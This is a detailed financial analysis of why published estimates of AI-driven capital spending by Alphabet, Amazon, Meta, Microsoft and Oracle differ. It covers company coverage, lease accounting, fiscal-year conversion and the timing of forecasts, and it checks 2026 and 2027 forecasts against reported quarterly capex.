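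For these reasons, actual spending could well fall above or below the range. Oracle spent $5.7 billion more in fiscal 2026 than it had forecast halfway through the year, and a late delivery could just as easily take a company below its guidance. The sum is useful for showing which companies an estimate includes, because a reader can subtract individual companies from it. A lender who sees a total of $820 billion can subtract Oracle and check whether the remaining $732 billion agrees with a four-company estimate.

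### Totals that include the wrong companies

Two totals can agree and still cover different companies. In June, Axios reported that the usual five had said they would spend three quarters of a trillion dollars by the end of the year. At the end of July, Morales reported $745 billion, which matches the guidance of four companies. The Axios total also includes Oracle. The four companies' April guidance plus the $50 billion that Oracle then expected for fiscal 2026 comes to $745–775 billion, which fits the Axios figure. The four had added more than $20 billion to their stated plans since April, but comparing the two totals directly would suggest that plans had not changed or had shrunk slightly.

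The same mistake inflates growth rates. Comparing NDTV's midpoint for 2026 with Goldman's figure for 2027 gives growth of 62% instead of 54%, because only Goldman's figure includes Oracle. When two totals for the same year differ by $55–95 billion, the first explanation to check is that only one includes Oracle, because Oracle's spending falls in that range on every reasonable definition.

Smaller additions are harder to notice. SpaceX makes up less than 2% of the total in Goldman's note on AI computing, so readers can't detect it from the size of the total, only from the breakdown by company. A total published without a breakdown therefore deserves less trust.

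Some articles change the group from one sentence to the next. Benzinga's *Bond Markets Are Rethinking Big Tech’s $1 Trillion+ a Year for AI* (2026) opens with Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. It then cites an estimate by the rating agency Moody's that capex "across the sector" could reach $785 billion in 2026, and later Moody's figure of about $460 billion for the direct debt of six companies (the usual five and CoreWeave, which rents out computing capacity for AI). The article does not state which companies the $785 billion covers, so a ratio of the debt to the capex may compare different groups.

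A longer list of companies does not guarantee a larger total. FactSet put the total debt of five companies at about $700 billion, $240 billion more than Moody's figure for the same five plus CoreWeave. Adding a company cannot reduce total debt, so the two figures must measure different things.

Including a company such as CoreWeave can also cause double counting. Suppose CoreWeave spends $10 billion on a data center and rents it to Microsoft under a finance lease. If Microsoft includes the lease in its capex and CoreWeave includes the construction, a combined total counts the building twice. The risk is smaller in a total for the largest companies alone, but it remains because they can rent capacity from one another.

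"Hyperscaler" can also include Chinese companies with large clouds, such as Alibaba and Tencent. The market-research firm TrendForce and S&P both forecast spending for wider groups than the usual five. When a forecast uses words such as "global" or "major cloud providers", readers have reason to check which companies it includes. An estimate of borrowing in the American bond market should exclude the Chinese companies, because Alibaba's spending is of very little use in predicting how many more bonds Amazon will sell.

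## Matching the kind of spending and the twelve months

Two totals for the same five companies can differ by $100 billion because the companies define capex differently and two of them do not report by calendar year.

| Company | What its reported capex contains | Fiscal year ends |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Cash paid for property and equipment | December |
| Amazon | Cash paid for property and equipment, minus proceeds from sales and incentives | December |
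| Meta | Cash paid for property and equipment, plus principal payments on finance leases | December |
| Microsoft | Property and equipment received, plus the full value of new finance leases | June |
| Oracle | Cash paid for property and equipment, including equipment that customers prepay | May |

### How leases and prepayments change the figure

Suppose a company acquires a $10 billion data center through a ten-year finance lease at 5% interest. Microsoft's measure adds the full $10 billion to capex when the lease begins. Meta's adds only the part of each payment that repays principal, about $0.8 billion in the first year. Alphabet's measure covers only cash purchases, so it excludes the lease entirely.

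For April to June 2026, Microsoft (2026) reported capex of $41 billion, including $5.6 billion of finance leases. It paid $35.8 billion in cash for property and equipment. The leases and the cash add up to slightly more than $41 billion, mainly because Microsoft often receives equipment in one quarter and pays for it in another.

Only the cash payments reduce free cash flow. Microsoft's operations produced $55.4 billion that quarter, which left $19.6 billion of free cash flow after those payments. Subtracting the $41 billion of capex instead would give $14.4 billion. FactSet found Microsoft's guidance to be higher than analysts' estimates because analysts often forecast the cash figure, so the gap does not mean that they doubt Microsoft's plans.

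An operating lease is closer to ordinary rent, and no company in the group counts it as capex. Under American accounting rules, a lease is generally a finance lease if it covers most of the asset's remaining life, which accountants commonly take to mean at least 75%. When Microsoft assumed a data center lasts 15 years, a 15-year lease covered the building's whole life. Now that it assumes 25 years, the same lease covers only 60% and can count as an operating lease if it also passes the other tests. This change lowered Microsoft's 2026 guidance by about $15 billion, although its plans stayed the same. Readers who saw only the title of The Star's *Microsoft sees strong cash flow, lower capex* (2026) could have thought Microsoft was building less.

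Rent on an operating lease reduces operating cash flow, and Microsoft said that higher operating lease payments had already held back its cash flow in the June quarter. Principal repayments on a finance lease do not reduce operating cash flow, because companies report them with their other debt repayments. Moving from finance leases to operating leases therefore lowers reported capex at once and free cash flow later.

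Oracle's capex figure includes equipment that customers prepay for. Oracle (2026) reported capex of $28.5 billion for June to August 2026, but a "net cash outlay" of $18.0 billion. The net cash outlay is capex minus $11.4 billion of customer prepayments, plus $0.8 billion that Oracle repaid on short-term financing connected with its purchases.

The net figure is useful for estimating how much Oracle has to find from other sources, but not for calculating free cash flow, because Oracle's operating cash flow of $23.1 billion already includes the prepayments. Subtracting the full $28.5 billion of capex from operating cash flow gives Oracle's reported free cash flow of minus $5.4 billion. Subtracting only the net outlay counts the prepayments twice and gives plus $5.1 billion.

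Oracle had already received $4.6 billion in prepayments from March to May, so $70 billion is too high for its net spending in the twelve months to November. The estimate from its quarterly net figures is about $64 billion, which lowers the five-company midpoint for 2026 from $803 billion to about $796 billion, still very close to Goldman's $800 billion.

### Why the 2025 totals differ

Definitions affect the total even for a completed year. Vanguard puts the five companies' 2025 capex at $416 billion, while the bank Morgan Stanley puts it at $449 billion.

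Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* provides the most useful clue to the $33 billion gap. Its total is also $416 billion, but it covers four companies, without Oracle, and includes infrastructure that Amazon, Meta and Microsoft acquired through finance leases.

Compare the Cloud's *Oracle leads hyperscaler CapEx surge with 431% infrastructure spend growth since 2022* puts Oracle's 2025 capex at $35.5 billion. Subtracting this from Vanguard's total leaves about $380 billion for the other four companies, $36 billion less than Platformonomics's total for the same four. Vanguard's total probably leaves out finance leases. If so, the two $416 billion totals match only because Oracle's capex was about as large as the other companies' finance leases.

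Adding Oracle to the Platformonomics total gives about $452 billion, close to Morgan Stanley's figure. The credit-research firm CreditSights expected capex of about $750 billion in 2026, up 67% (Chalfin and Pugh, 2026, *Tech*), which implies a similar total of about $449 billion for 2025.

Finance leases were large enough to account for the gap. Rallies' *Microsoft Secures $250B OpenAI Deal, Records $34.9B Q1 Capex* reports that Microsoft's were $11.1 billion in July to September 2025 alone. Amazon's incentives could explain some of the few billion dollars still unaccounted for, as could the choice between counting Meta's leases in full and only its repayments.

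Finance leases also explain how one total for 2025 could be $410 billion for four companies and Vanguard's only $416 billion for five. The $410 billion is probably the sum of what the four companies reported, including Microsoft's leases. Unlike Vanguard's figure, it can therefore be compared with the four companies' guidance for 2026, which uses the same definitions.

*The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (Axios, February 2026) cited Bloomberg's calculation that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had spent $359 billion in 2025. That is about $20 billion less than Vanguard's total without Oracle, although Vanguard's data also come from Bloomberg. The gap may arise because Bloomberg used Microsoft's fiscal 2025, which ended in June 2025, but Axios gives no breakdown that would confirm this.

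Growth rates depend heavily on the choice of base. Axios compared the $359 billion with planned 2026 spending of about $650 billion, a rise of 81%. From a base of $410 billion, the rise would be 59%. The Bloomberg consensus of $777 billion for five companies is 87% above Vanguard's 2025 figure but 73% above Morgan Stanley's. If the analysts in the consensus included some of Microsoft's finance leases, part of the 87% comes from a change in definition.

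Using only cash purchases avoids most of these problems. Poleg's *Hyperscaler capital expenditure, quarterly* takes the cash-flow lines from all five companies' filings and adds a quarter only when every company has reported. The series is consistent over time, but it understates how much new capacity Microsoft obtains.

### Converting fiscal years to calendar years

A fiscal year takes its name from the calendar year in which it ends. Microsoft's fiscal 2026 ran from July 2025 to June 2026, and Oracle's ran from June 2025 to May 2026, so seven of the twelve months in Oracle's fiscal 2026 were in 2025. Calendarization means adding up the quarters that best match the calendar year. For both companies, the formula is:

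**Calendar 2026 = third and fourth quarters of fiscal 2026 + first and second quarters of fiscal 2027**

| Capex, $ billion | Microsoft's months | Microsoft | Oracle's months | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter, fiscal 2026 | January–March | 31.9 | December–February | 18.6 |
| Fourth quarter, fiscal 2026 | April–June | 41.0 | March–May | 16.5 |
| First quarter, fiscal 2027 | July–September | 45.2 | June–August | 28.5 |
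| Second quarter, fiscal 2027 (forecast) | October–December | About 52 | September–November | 20.5–28.5 |
| **Calendar 2026** | | **About 170** | | **84–92** |

Microsoft's March quarter figure comes from The Standard's *Microsoft cloud forecast beats estimates driven by AI revenue surpasses US100 bln*. The September quarter figure comes from Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*, who notes that Microsoft had forecast more than $50 billion. The last quarter's figure is calculated by subtracting the earlier quarters from the company's new forecast for the year, about $170 billion, which 陆 (2026) reported at the end of October in *微软最新财报出炉*. The result is consistent with Microsoft's separate forecast of more than $50 billion for that quarter. The new annual forecast is $5 billion below the July figure, which explains why EconoTimes's October total for four companies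 was $5 billion lower than the companies' July guidance suggested.

The formula fits Microsoft exactly, but Oracle's quarters start and end a month before calendar quarters. To correct for this, a reader can count two thirds of Oracle's December–February quarter and add a third of the same quarter a year later. This changes the range only slightly, from $84–92 billion to about $85–91 billion.

A common shortcut gives a worse result. It weights each fiscal year's spending by the share of its months that fall in the calendar year. For Oracle in 2026, that means adding five twelfths of the $55.7 billion for fiscal 2026 to seven twelfths of the $90 billion for fiscal 2027, which gives about $76 billion, at least $8 billion too low. The shortcut assumes that a company spends evenly through the year, but Oracle spent $8.5 billion in the first quarter of fiscal 2026 and more than three times as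 much in the first quarter of fiscal 2027.

Using fiscal years without conversion causes a larger error. Microsoft's fiscal 2026 includes July to December 2025, while calendar 2026 includes July to December 2026 instead. Microsoft spent $34.9 billion in July to September 2025 (Directions on Microsoft, 2025) and $45.2 billion in the same months of 2026. That quarter alone makes spending in fiscal 2026 about $10 billion lower than in calendar 2026. If spending in October to December also grows by 30%, the full difference will be about $22 billion.

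For Oracle, the difference is $28–36 billion. Adding both companies' fiscal 2026 spending to the other three companies' calendar 2026 spending would therefore underestimate the group's spending by $50–58 billion, which is about as much as Oracle's entire fiscal 2026 spending.

### From $690 billion to $800 billion

In July, FactSet published two totals for the same five companies. It put their cash capex for fiscal 2026 at $690 billion and their guidance for calendar 2026, including finance leases and customer prepayments, at close to $800 billion. FactSet did not publish a reconciliation of the two totals, but the guidance available at the time is enough to reconstruct one.

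| $ billion | Cash, fiscal 2026 | Guidance, with leases and prepayments |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 185 | 185 |
| Amazon | 200 | 200 |
| Meta | 135 | 135 |
| Microsoft | About 114 | 190 |
| Oracle | 56 | 90 |
| **Five companies** | **About 690** | **800** |

The figures for Alphabet, Amazon and Meta are the same in both columns because FactSet found that analysts' estimates were close to guidance. Oracle's $90 billion is roughly its guidance for fiscal 2027. Microsoft's $114 billion is the $690 billion minus the other companies' figures. It averages $28–29 billion a quarter, which is plausible because Microsoft spent about $24 billion, excluding finance leases, in the first quarter of that year and paid $35.8 billion in the last.

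If this reconstruction is right, the whole $110 billion gap comes from Microsoft and Oracle. Both totals would then reflect the same plans at the other three companies and the same pace of building across the group.

If JPMorgan's $697 billion is also a cash total, as its closeness to FactSet's figure suggests, the $103 billion gap between it and Goldman's $800 billion mostly reflects leases, prepayments and differences in fiscal years. A lender would make a serious mistake by treating that gap as extra borrowing, because a finance lease comes with its own funding and Oracle customers who prepay have already supplied the cash.

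### Leases that have not begun

These totals all leave out data center leases that companies have signed but that have not started. Companies usually sign while the building is still under construction. They record a liability only when the landlord makes the building available, so until then the commitment appears in the notes to the accounts. Once the lease starts, it may count toward Microsoft's capex as a finance lease, or it may be an operating lease, which no company counts as capex.

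The amounts have grown faster than capex.

| Estimate for the five companies | Leases not yet begun |
|---|---|
| Moody's, February 2026 | $662 billion |
| FactSet, July 2026 | About $820 billion |
| Moody's, September 2026 | More than $1 trillion |
| Sean, November 2026 | About $1.3 trillion |

Gerut reported the February figure, and 杨 reported the September one in *警示AI信用风险，穆迪：美国五大巨头表外义务3年翻至8倍*. The latest total, from *Leases Not Yet Commenced* (Sean, 2026), is almost double the February figure. At the end of June, Microsoft alone had $329.1 billion of these leases, due to start between fiscal 2027 and fiscal 2033. Oracle had $248 billion early in the year.

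The companies will pay the $1.3 trillion over many years, so adding it all to one year's capex would be wrong. Oracle's leases run for 15 to 19 years and Microsoft's for up to 20. If the average is 15 years, the payments come to about $87 billion a year once every lease has started. Discounted at 5%, they are worth about $900 billion today. The rent also has to cover the landlords' interest and profit, so the total is more than the buildings cost.

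Some reports add purchase commitments, which are contracts to buy things such as chips and electricity in the future. In July, *No, Big Tech Isn't Hiding $1.65 Trillion of Debt* (Leung, 2026) examined a widely shared claim based on such a sum. It found $821.4 billion of leases not yet begun and $829.2 billion of purchase commitments in the companies' filings, but only about $430 billion of actual debt. Much of the committed purchasing will appear in capex when the equipment arrives, so adding the commitments to a capex forecast would count those purchases twice.

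These wider totals also change quickly. Leung's total rose from $1.65 trillion to $2.14 trillion when Alphabet published its next filing. By September, Moody's counted $1.57 trillion of purchase commitments and $137 billion of guarantees, which brought its total with leases to about $2.8 trillion. Moody's pointed out that not every commitment will lead to a cash payment.

The earlier amounts that 杨 gives for the companies' leases, purchases and guarantees add up to about $1.24 trillion, so commitments somewhat more than doubled by September. Gerut gave "total commitments" in February as $969 billion, which must have covered less. Starting from that figure makes it look as if commitments almost tripled.

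In November, the US Federal Reserve found that seven companies had about $3 trillion of AI commitments that they did not carry on their balance sheets as debt (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*). Moody's figure of $2.8 trillion covered five companies, so the difference between the two totals is weak evidence of growth.

### Data centers that other companies own

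Some of the leased buildings belong to a separate company, often one that investors created for a single project. In the usual arrangement, according to BIS, investors put in equity, the new company borrows the rest privately, and the hyperscaler takes a minority stake and signs a long lease or a contract to buy the capacity. The rent repays the debt. The construction cost is not part of the hyperscaler's capex, even if the hyperscaler is the only tenant.

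Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana is the best-known example. A company called Beignet Investor raised $30 billion for it, according to World Finance's *Is computing power ABS on the horizon to fund AI?*. Private credit funds, which lend investors' money outside the banking system and the public bond market, provided $27 billion, and the asset manager Blue Owl supplied the other $3 billion as equity. The $30 billion is more than a fifth of what Meta plans to spend in 2026, though the construction will take several years. Bond investors may count the $27 billion as Meta's debt even if accountants don't.

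How much capex leaves out depends on how much of the project the other company owns. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that a 200-megawatt AI campus costs $8.2 billion, with $2.2 billion for the building, $0.4 billion for power and $5.6 billion for computing equipment. A hyperscaler that owns everything reports $8.2 billion of capex over the life of the project. If it rents the building and power under an operating lease and buys only the equipment, it reports $5.6 billion. If it rents the equipment as well, it may report no capex. Van Nieuwerburgh finds that outside ownership is beginning to spread from buildings to chips, so reported capex could become a less complete measure of construction.

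Estimates of the missing amount are rough. In *The economics of the AI boom*, published on a personal research site, vikrambahure calculates that including such projects would raise 2026 spending from $646 billion to about $786 billion. That total is close to Bloomberg's summer consensus figures of $777 billion and $791 billion only by coincidence, because the consensus covers capex that the companies themselves will report, and much of the $786 billion would never appear there.

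### Total capex and spending on AI

None of the hyperscalers spends only on AI, though news reports often call all of their capex "AI spending". Amazon has the largest budget and the widest range of other uses for it. Platformonomics points out that Amazon's capex includes warehouses, delivery vehicles and satellites. If these took a fifth of its $220 billion in 2026, counting all capex as AI spending would overstate the five companies' AI total by $44 billion from Amazon alone.

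The share of capex spent on computing equipment is a poor substitute for the AI share. FactSet expects processors and servers to account for about 60% of the total in 2026, but some of those servers run ordinary websites and business software. Many of the new buildings, which fall outside the 60%, exist only to house AI chips. The AI share could therefore be higher or lower than 60%.

Lease accounting distorts this split too. 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026) reports that short-lived assets such as chips made up about 75% of Microsoft's capex in July to September 2026, up from half in the same quarter of 2025, and concludes that the company is giving priority to equipment that can quickly earn revenue. But the 2025 figure included $11.1 billion of finance leases, mainly for large data center sites, and without them the short-lived share was already about 73%. Microsoft's spending on short-lived assets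 roughly doubled, from about $17 billion to about $34 billion, but most of the change in their share comes from the leases.

Total capex is the better starting point for estimating borrowing, because Amazon has to pay for warehouses as well as AI chips, and its bonds do not usually finance only one or the other. The share spent on AI matters more for judging whether the investment will earn enough to repay lenders, since a warehouse can keep earning money even if demand for AI disappoints.

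## Allowing for the date of an estimate

Estimates of the five companies' capex for 2026 rose by about $200 billion between December 2025 and September 2026. A forecast from December can therefore be far below one from September even if both forecasters would now give the same number.

In December 2025, a blog post by the engineering society IEEE ComSoc, *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025*, described forecasts of more than $600 billion as widespread. *Raising Hyperscaler Capex 2026 Estimates* (Chalfin and Pugh, 2026) lists the three totals CreditSights gave over the winter, the last of which was about $750 billion in February. Morgan Stanley raised its total from $765 billion to $805 billion after the companies reported first-quarter results. The bond manager PIMCO (2026) tracked the consensus, and LPL Research's *Hyperscalers Plan to Live Up to Their Name* (2026)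 used Bloomberg's median estimates. *What bubble?* (Estrada, 2026) reported JPMorgan's midyear forecast.

| Date | 2026 capex | Forecaster | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | About $600 billion | CreditSights | Five |
| December 2025 | Over $600 billion | Various, in IEEE ComSoc | Five |
| Start of 2026 | About $480 billion | Consensus, in PIMCO | Five |
| January 2026 | About $620 billion | CreditSights | Five |
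| 9 February | About $750 billion | CreditSights | Five |
| 10 February | Just over $600 billion | Bloomberg median, in LPL Research | Probably four, without Oracle |
| Before first-quarter results | $765 billion | Morgan Stanley | Five |
| After first-quarter results | $805 billion | Morgan Stanley | Five |
| May | Nearly $690 billion | Consensus, in PIMCO | Five |
| 25 June | $650 billion | JPMorgan, in Estrada | Not named |
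| 31 July | $777 billion | Bloomberg consensus, in Vanguard | Five |
| 3 August | $791 billion | Bloomberg consensus, in Gupta and Roberts | Five |
| 25 September | About $800 billion | Probably a consensus, in Goldman's note | Five |

The totals do not rise steadily down the table, because forecasters disagreed with one another as well as revising their own estimates. In January, CreditSights was about $140 billion above the consensus. Part of that gap probably came from a difference in definition, because CreditSights seems to have included finance leases. It also had higher forecasts for Alphabet, Amazon and Meta than other analysts did, and those companies' guidance over the following weeks was higher still.

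The date cannot explain why CreditSights' and Bloomberg's estimates, made on consecutive days in February, differed by almost $150 billion. LPL Research lists about $125 billion for Meta, $180 billion for Alphabet, $200 billion for Amazon and $105 billion for Microsoft's fiscal year to June. These add up to $610 billion, so the total excludes Oracle. Futurum's *AI Capex 2026* (2026) put Oracle at $50 billion that month. CreditSights expected Microsoft to spend about 47% of its calendar 2026 sales on capex, or at least $155 billion, $50 billion more than the fiscal-year figure. Oracle and Microsoft account for about $100 billion of the gap.

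First-quarter results changed forecasts for 2027 much more than those for 2026. Morgan Stanley added $40 billion to its 2026 total but $165 billion to its 2027 total, which went from $951 billion to $1.116 trillion. This raised the growth it expected in capex in 2027 from 24% to 39%. By late August the bank expected more than $1.2 trillion of cash capex in 2027, according to 金融界's *摩根士丹利研报，七家科技巨头，AI表外承诺超3.1万亿美元* (2026), a machine-written summary of the bank's research.

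### Why estimates move in steps

Four of the five companies report results in late January or early February, late April, late July and late October. They usually update their guidance at the same time, so analysts' revisions cluster after those dates. CreditSights added only about $20 billion to its estimate between November and January, then about $130 billion more within a month, once the companies had given their guidance for the year.

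Bloomberg's consensus rose by $14 billion between Friday 31 July and Monday 3 August. Amazon had raised its guidance by $20 billion on the Thursday, and the consensus was probably still rising after Friday because some analysts had not yet updated their forecasts. If ten analysts cover a company and seven of them add $20 billion to their forecasts straight away, the average rises by only $14 billion until the other three do the same.

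Over the next seven weeks the total barely moved, if Goldman's $800 billion is a consensus figure. The age of an estimate in weeks is therefore a poor measure of how out of date it is. On 25 September, an estimate from 10 August was more than six weeks old but included nearly everything the companies had announced, except for Oracle, which reported in September. An estimate from 20 July was only three weeks older, but it came before the second-quarter results of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft.

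Old estimates also stay in circulation because later articles repeat them. On 1 May, *Hyperscalers Hit $700 Billion in 2026 AI Spending Plans* (Ehsan, 2026) quoted the host of a Reuters podcast saying that the total had passed $700 billion. Repeating this in September would have been correct, because $800 billion is also more than $700 billion, but it would have left out a whole round of increases. The best check is to find the date of the underlying data, which is often in small print under a chart, and then see which companies have reported since.

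### How much the date explains of JPMorgan's lower estimate

JPMorgan's estimate of $697 billion dates from between June and 10 August, so it may not include the increases that companies announced in late July. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta raised the midpoints of their guidance by a total of $37.5 billion. Microsoft lowered its figure because of a change in lease accounting, and this reduction can be ignored if JPMorgan was counting cash. If JPMorgan's estimate left out the increases, adding them would bring it to about $735 billion, so its date could explain at most a little over a third of the $103 billion gap to Goldman's $800 billion.

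Two pieces of evidence conflict on whether JPMorgan made the estimate before or after those results. FactSet's July total for cash capex in fiscal 2026 was $690 billion before the increases and would have been about $728 billion after them. JPMorgan's figure is much closer to $690 billion, which suggests that it came before the results. But JPMorgan's midyear outlook gave $650 billion on 25 June. If the same analysts produced both figures, they added $47 billion within about six weeks, and the July results would be the obvious reason. The two figures may also come from different departments with different definitions, in which case the difference between them is not evidence of the date.

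JPMorgan's estimate of $697 billion is slightly above the earlier analyst consensus that PIMCO reports, which was almost $690 billion in May. JPMorgan therefore looks less cautious than it did beside the September estimates. Its figure may have been an ordinary spring estimate that people were still quoting in the autumn.

Adding the whole later rise in the consensus to JPMorgan's figure would be a mistake, though. The consensus had risen by $100 billion by 3 August, far more than the companies had added to their guidance in July. In May, some analysts had probably not yet updated their estimates to reflect the April guidance, and PIMCO's total may have used a narrower definition than Bloomberg's. Adding the announced changes one company at a time avoids both problems.

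### More equipment, dearer parts and earlier delivery

Suppose a company raises its capex plan from $100 billion to $110 billion. If it is buying a tenth more servers, it will have more capacity to rent out and more revenue to repay its lenders. If the increase is due to more expensive memory, the company still needs another $10 billion but gets no extra capacity. If a supplier delivers $10 billion of servers in December 2026 instead of January 2027, capex rises in 2026 and falls by the same amount in 2027, so the company needs the same money a few weeks sooner.

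Higher prices explain a large part of the increase in the 2026 estimates. Amazon attributed its extra $20 billion to memory costs. A comment below the IEEE ComSoc post, apparently copied from a newspaper, attributes about $25 billion of Microsoft's planned $190 billion to "higher component pricing". In *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), the January figures for the four largest companies add up to about $645 billion at their midpoints, including an estimate of $140 billion for Microsoft. By July the total was about $748 billion under Microsoft's old accounting, so the two amounts, $45 billion together, would be more than two fifths of the increase.

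That share is approximate. It may be too large, because the January estimate for Microsoft may already have included some of the higher prices. It may also be too small, because Alphabet and Meta cited component costs as well, according to the same comment, but gave no amounts.

The companies were also building more. Between April and June, Microsoft added a gigawatt of capacity and opened 31 data centers, and it expected to roughly double its capacity in two years. That is growth of about 41% a year, while Microsoft's capex for the quarter was more than 70% higher than a year earlier. Higher prices, payments for capacity that will open later, and a shift toward more expensive equipment can each account for some of the difference.

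Companies changed their spending forecasts when schedules changed. Alphabet raised its guidance in July partly because it was building faster. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its forecast for the year by $5 billion in October because of delayed "third party capacity deliveries". Microsoft had forecast about $50 billion for July to September and spent $45.2 billion, so that quarter's shortfall was about the size of the whole cut. Lenders would be wrong to read the cut as a sign of weaker demand, because much of the money will probably appear in 2027 capex instead.

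That quarter also shows how fast a forecast can go wrong. Before Microsoft announced its new lease accounting and its own lower forecast, analysts had expected it to spend $56 billion, according to The Star. A mid-July estimate was therefore almost $11 billion too high, mainly because of accounting and late deliveries, even though the quarter had already begun.

### What Nvidia's share of spending shows

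*Hyperscale capex dollar is buying less Nvidia* (Chen, 2026), an article in the technology newspaper DIGITIMES, compares the capital spending of the five largest cloud operators with the hyperscale revenue of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. In the June quarter the operators spent $181.5 billion on property and equipment, 87% more than a year earlier, and Nvidia's revenue from hyperscale customers was $48.7 billion. That is 26.8 cents for every dollar the operators spent, down from a peak of 33.2 cents three quarters earlier. At the peak share, Nvidia would have received about $60 billion, nearly $12 billion more than it did.

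Nvidia's share fell even though its hyperscale revenue grew, because total spending grew faster. The same companies spent between $110 billion and $125 billion in the quarter when the share peaked, depending on how leases are treated. Nvidia's 33.2% share of that was $37–42 billion, so its hyperscale revenue grew by roughly 15–30% over the next nine months.

Chen's figures are only weak evidence that more expensive memory is taking a larger share of the budget. The companies may instead have spent more on buildings, or on chips that compete with Nvidia's. Microsoft, for example, was installing its own Maia 200 chip, which it said delivers 30% better performance per dollar than the latest other hardware in its data centers. Nvidia's products also contain memory, so higher memory prices could raise Nvidia's revenue too.

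The share also measures money, so it is a poor guide to the number of chips. Nvidia's quarter ends about a month later than most of its customers' quarters, and a customer may pay for a chip in a different quarter from the one in which Nvidia records the sale. Nvidia's sales are a less reliable indicator of total capex than they were in 2025.

### Checking the estimates against actual spending

By the end of October, the companies had reported three of the four quarters that make up 2026. The table uses each company's reported capex, including finance leases for Amazon and Microsoft. Oracle's quarters end a month earlier than the others'. The figures for Amazon's and Meta's first two quarters are calculated from the growth rates and running totals in Fitzgerald.

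| Capex, $ billion | March quarter | June quarter | September quarter | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About 46 | About 55 | 78.7 | About 179 |
| Alphabet | 35.7 | 44.9 | 51.4 | 132.0 |
| Meta | About 20 | About 31 | 34.9 | 85.8 |
| Microsoft | 31.9 | 41.0 | 45.2 | 118.1 |
| **Four companies** | **About 133** | **About 172** | **210** | **About 515** |
| Oracle | 18.6 | 16.5 | 28.5 | 63.6 |
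| **Five companies** | **About 152** | **About 188** | **About 239** | **About 579** |

The June total is about $7 billion higher than the $181.5 billion in DIGITIMES. Microsoft's finance leases account for most of the difference, since its cash payments were $5.2 billion lower than its reported capex. The totals otherwise agree well, which suggests that the calculated figures are about right.

Subtracting spending in the first nine months of 2026 from each September estimate for that year gives the amount the companies would have to spend in the last quarter for the estimate to be correct.

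| Estimate for 2026 | Companies | Needed in the last quarter | Compared with the September quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan, $697 billion | Five | $118 billion | 51% less |
| NDTV, $720 billion | Four | $205 billion | 2% less |
| NDTV, $760 billion | Four | $245 billion | 17% more |
| Goldman, $800 billion | Five | $221 billion | 7% less |

JPMorgan's estimate will almost certainly be too low for calendar 2026. For it to be right, the companies would have to halve their spending when they were all planning to increase it. The estimate still looks too low if it counts only cash capex. If cash capex was $10 billion a quarter below reported capex, the companies would have to spend only $148 billion, well under the June quarter's $181.5 billion. The estimate is closer as a forecast of cash capex in fiscal 2026, for which the October guidance implies about $730 billion. The $33 billion difference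 is close to what the companies added to their plans in late July.

Goldman's $800 billion looks slightly low. If all five companies repeated their September quarter spending, the total for 2026 would be about $818 billion. The October guidance from the four largest, plus $20.5–28.5 billion from Oracle, gives $804–832 billion. A serious supply problem could still bring the total below $800 billion.

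The $760 billion at the top of NDTV's range covers four companies. Reaching it would take much more spending in the final quarter than the $181 billion needed if Oracle were included. The four companies' guidance leaves $205–225 billion for that quarter, at least $20 billion too little.

The companies' guidance implies very different final quarters. To meet it, Alphabet has to spend $63–73 billion, 23–42% more than in the September quarter, and Meta has to spend $49–59 billion, at least 41% more. Amazon has only about $41 billion left of its planned $220 billion, little more than half of what it spent in the September quarter.

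Part of the reason is that Amazon's guidance covers cash capex, while the $78.7 billion includes finance leases. Fitzgerald says the $51.1 billion Amazon spent on its cloud business was over 73% of the company's capex, which implies a total of about $70 billion without the leases. Amazon would then have nearly $50 billion left, still about 30% less than it had just spent. It therefore seems more likely than the others to exceed its guidance, while Alphabet and Meta could easily fall short of theirs. If Amazon matched its September quarter and the other three reached the low ends of their ranges, the four would spend about $758 billion including leases, almost exactly NDTV's upper figure.

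Spending has risen so quickly during 2026 that a quarterly rate is a poor substitute for an annual total. Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, calculated that the usual five companies and SpaceX were investing at an annual rate of $1 trillion in the third quarter. Multiplying the five companies' September-quarter spending by four gives a similar figure, $955 billion, but their total for 2026 is likely to be $120–150 billion lower because they spent much less in the first half. Multiplying their March-quarter spending by four gives only about $608 billion.

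## Judging the forecasts for 2027

In the second half of 2026, forecasts of hyperscaler capex for 2027 ranged from $870 billion to more than $1.5 trillion. Much of that range disappears when the totals cover the same companies. Nobody can check the forecasts against results until the companies have reported on 2027, but recent quarterly spending shows how much spending would have to grow to reach each one.

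### Bringing the totals to the same five companies

The investment bank Jefferies had the lowest forecast. ANI's *AI Investment Boom Faces Rising Credit Risks* (2026) reported on 24 July that the bank expected four companies, apparently Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, to spend $695 billion in 2026 and $870 billion in 2027. The 2026 figure equals the sum of the low ends of the four companies' April guidance, so Jefferies probably relied on plans that were already going out of date.

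*AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027* (Gibson, 2026) describes research by the rating agency S&P on the usual five companies and SpaceX. The $1.3 trillion forecast appears only in the title, which doesn't specify whether it is one year's spending or a running total. It is much more likely to be one year's, because the five companies' guidance for 2026 alone comes to about $820 billion, so a two-year total of $1.3 trillion would mean that spending fell by about 40% in 2027.

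TrendForce has the highest total because it counts nine companies. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers' 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) lists them as the usual five plus ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, and gives an estimate of $957 billion for 2026. TrendForce's forecast for 2027 is $1.531 trillion, according to 东方财富网's *TrendForce：九大云服务供应商 2027 年资本支出总额有望突破 1.5 万亿美元* (2026).

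| Forecaster | Date in 2026 | Companies | 2027 capex | Growth on 2026 | Rough total for the usual five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jefferies | 24 July | Four | $870 billion | 25% | $950–985 billion |
| Bloomberg consensus | 31 July | Five | $1.08 trillion | 39% | $1.08 trillion |
| S&P | August | Six | Over $1.3 trillion | Not given | Nearly $1.3 trillion |
| Goldman Sachs | 25 September | Five | $1.2 trillion | 54% | $1.2 trillion |
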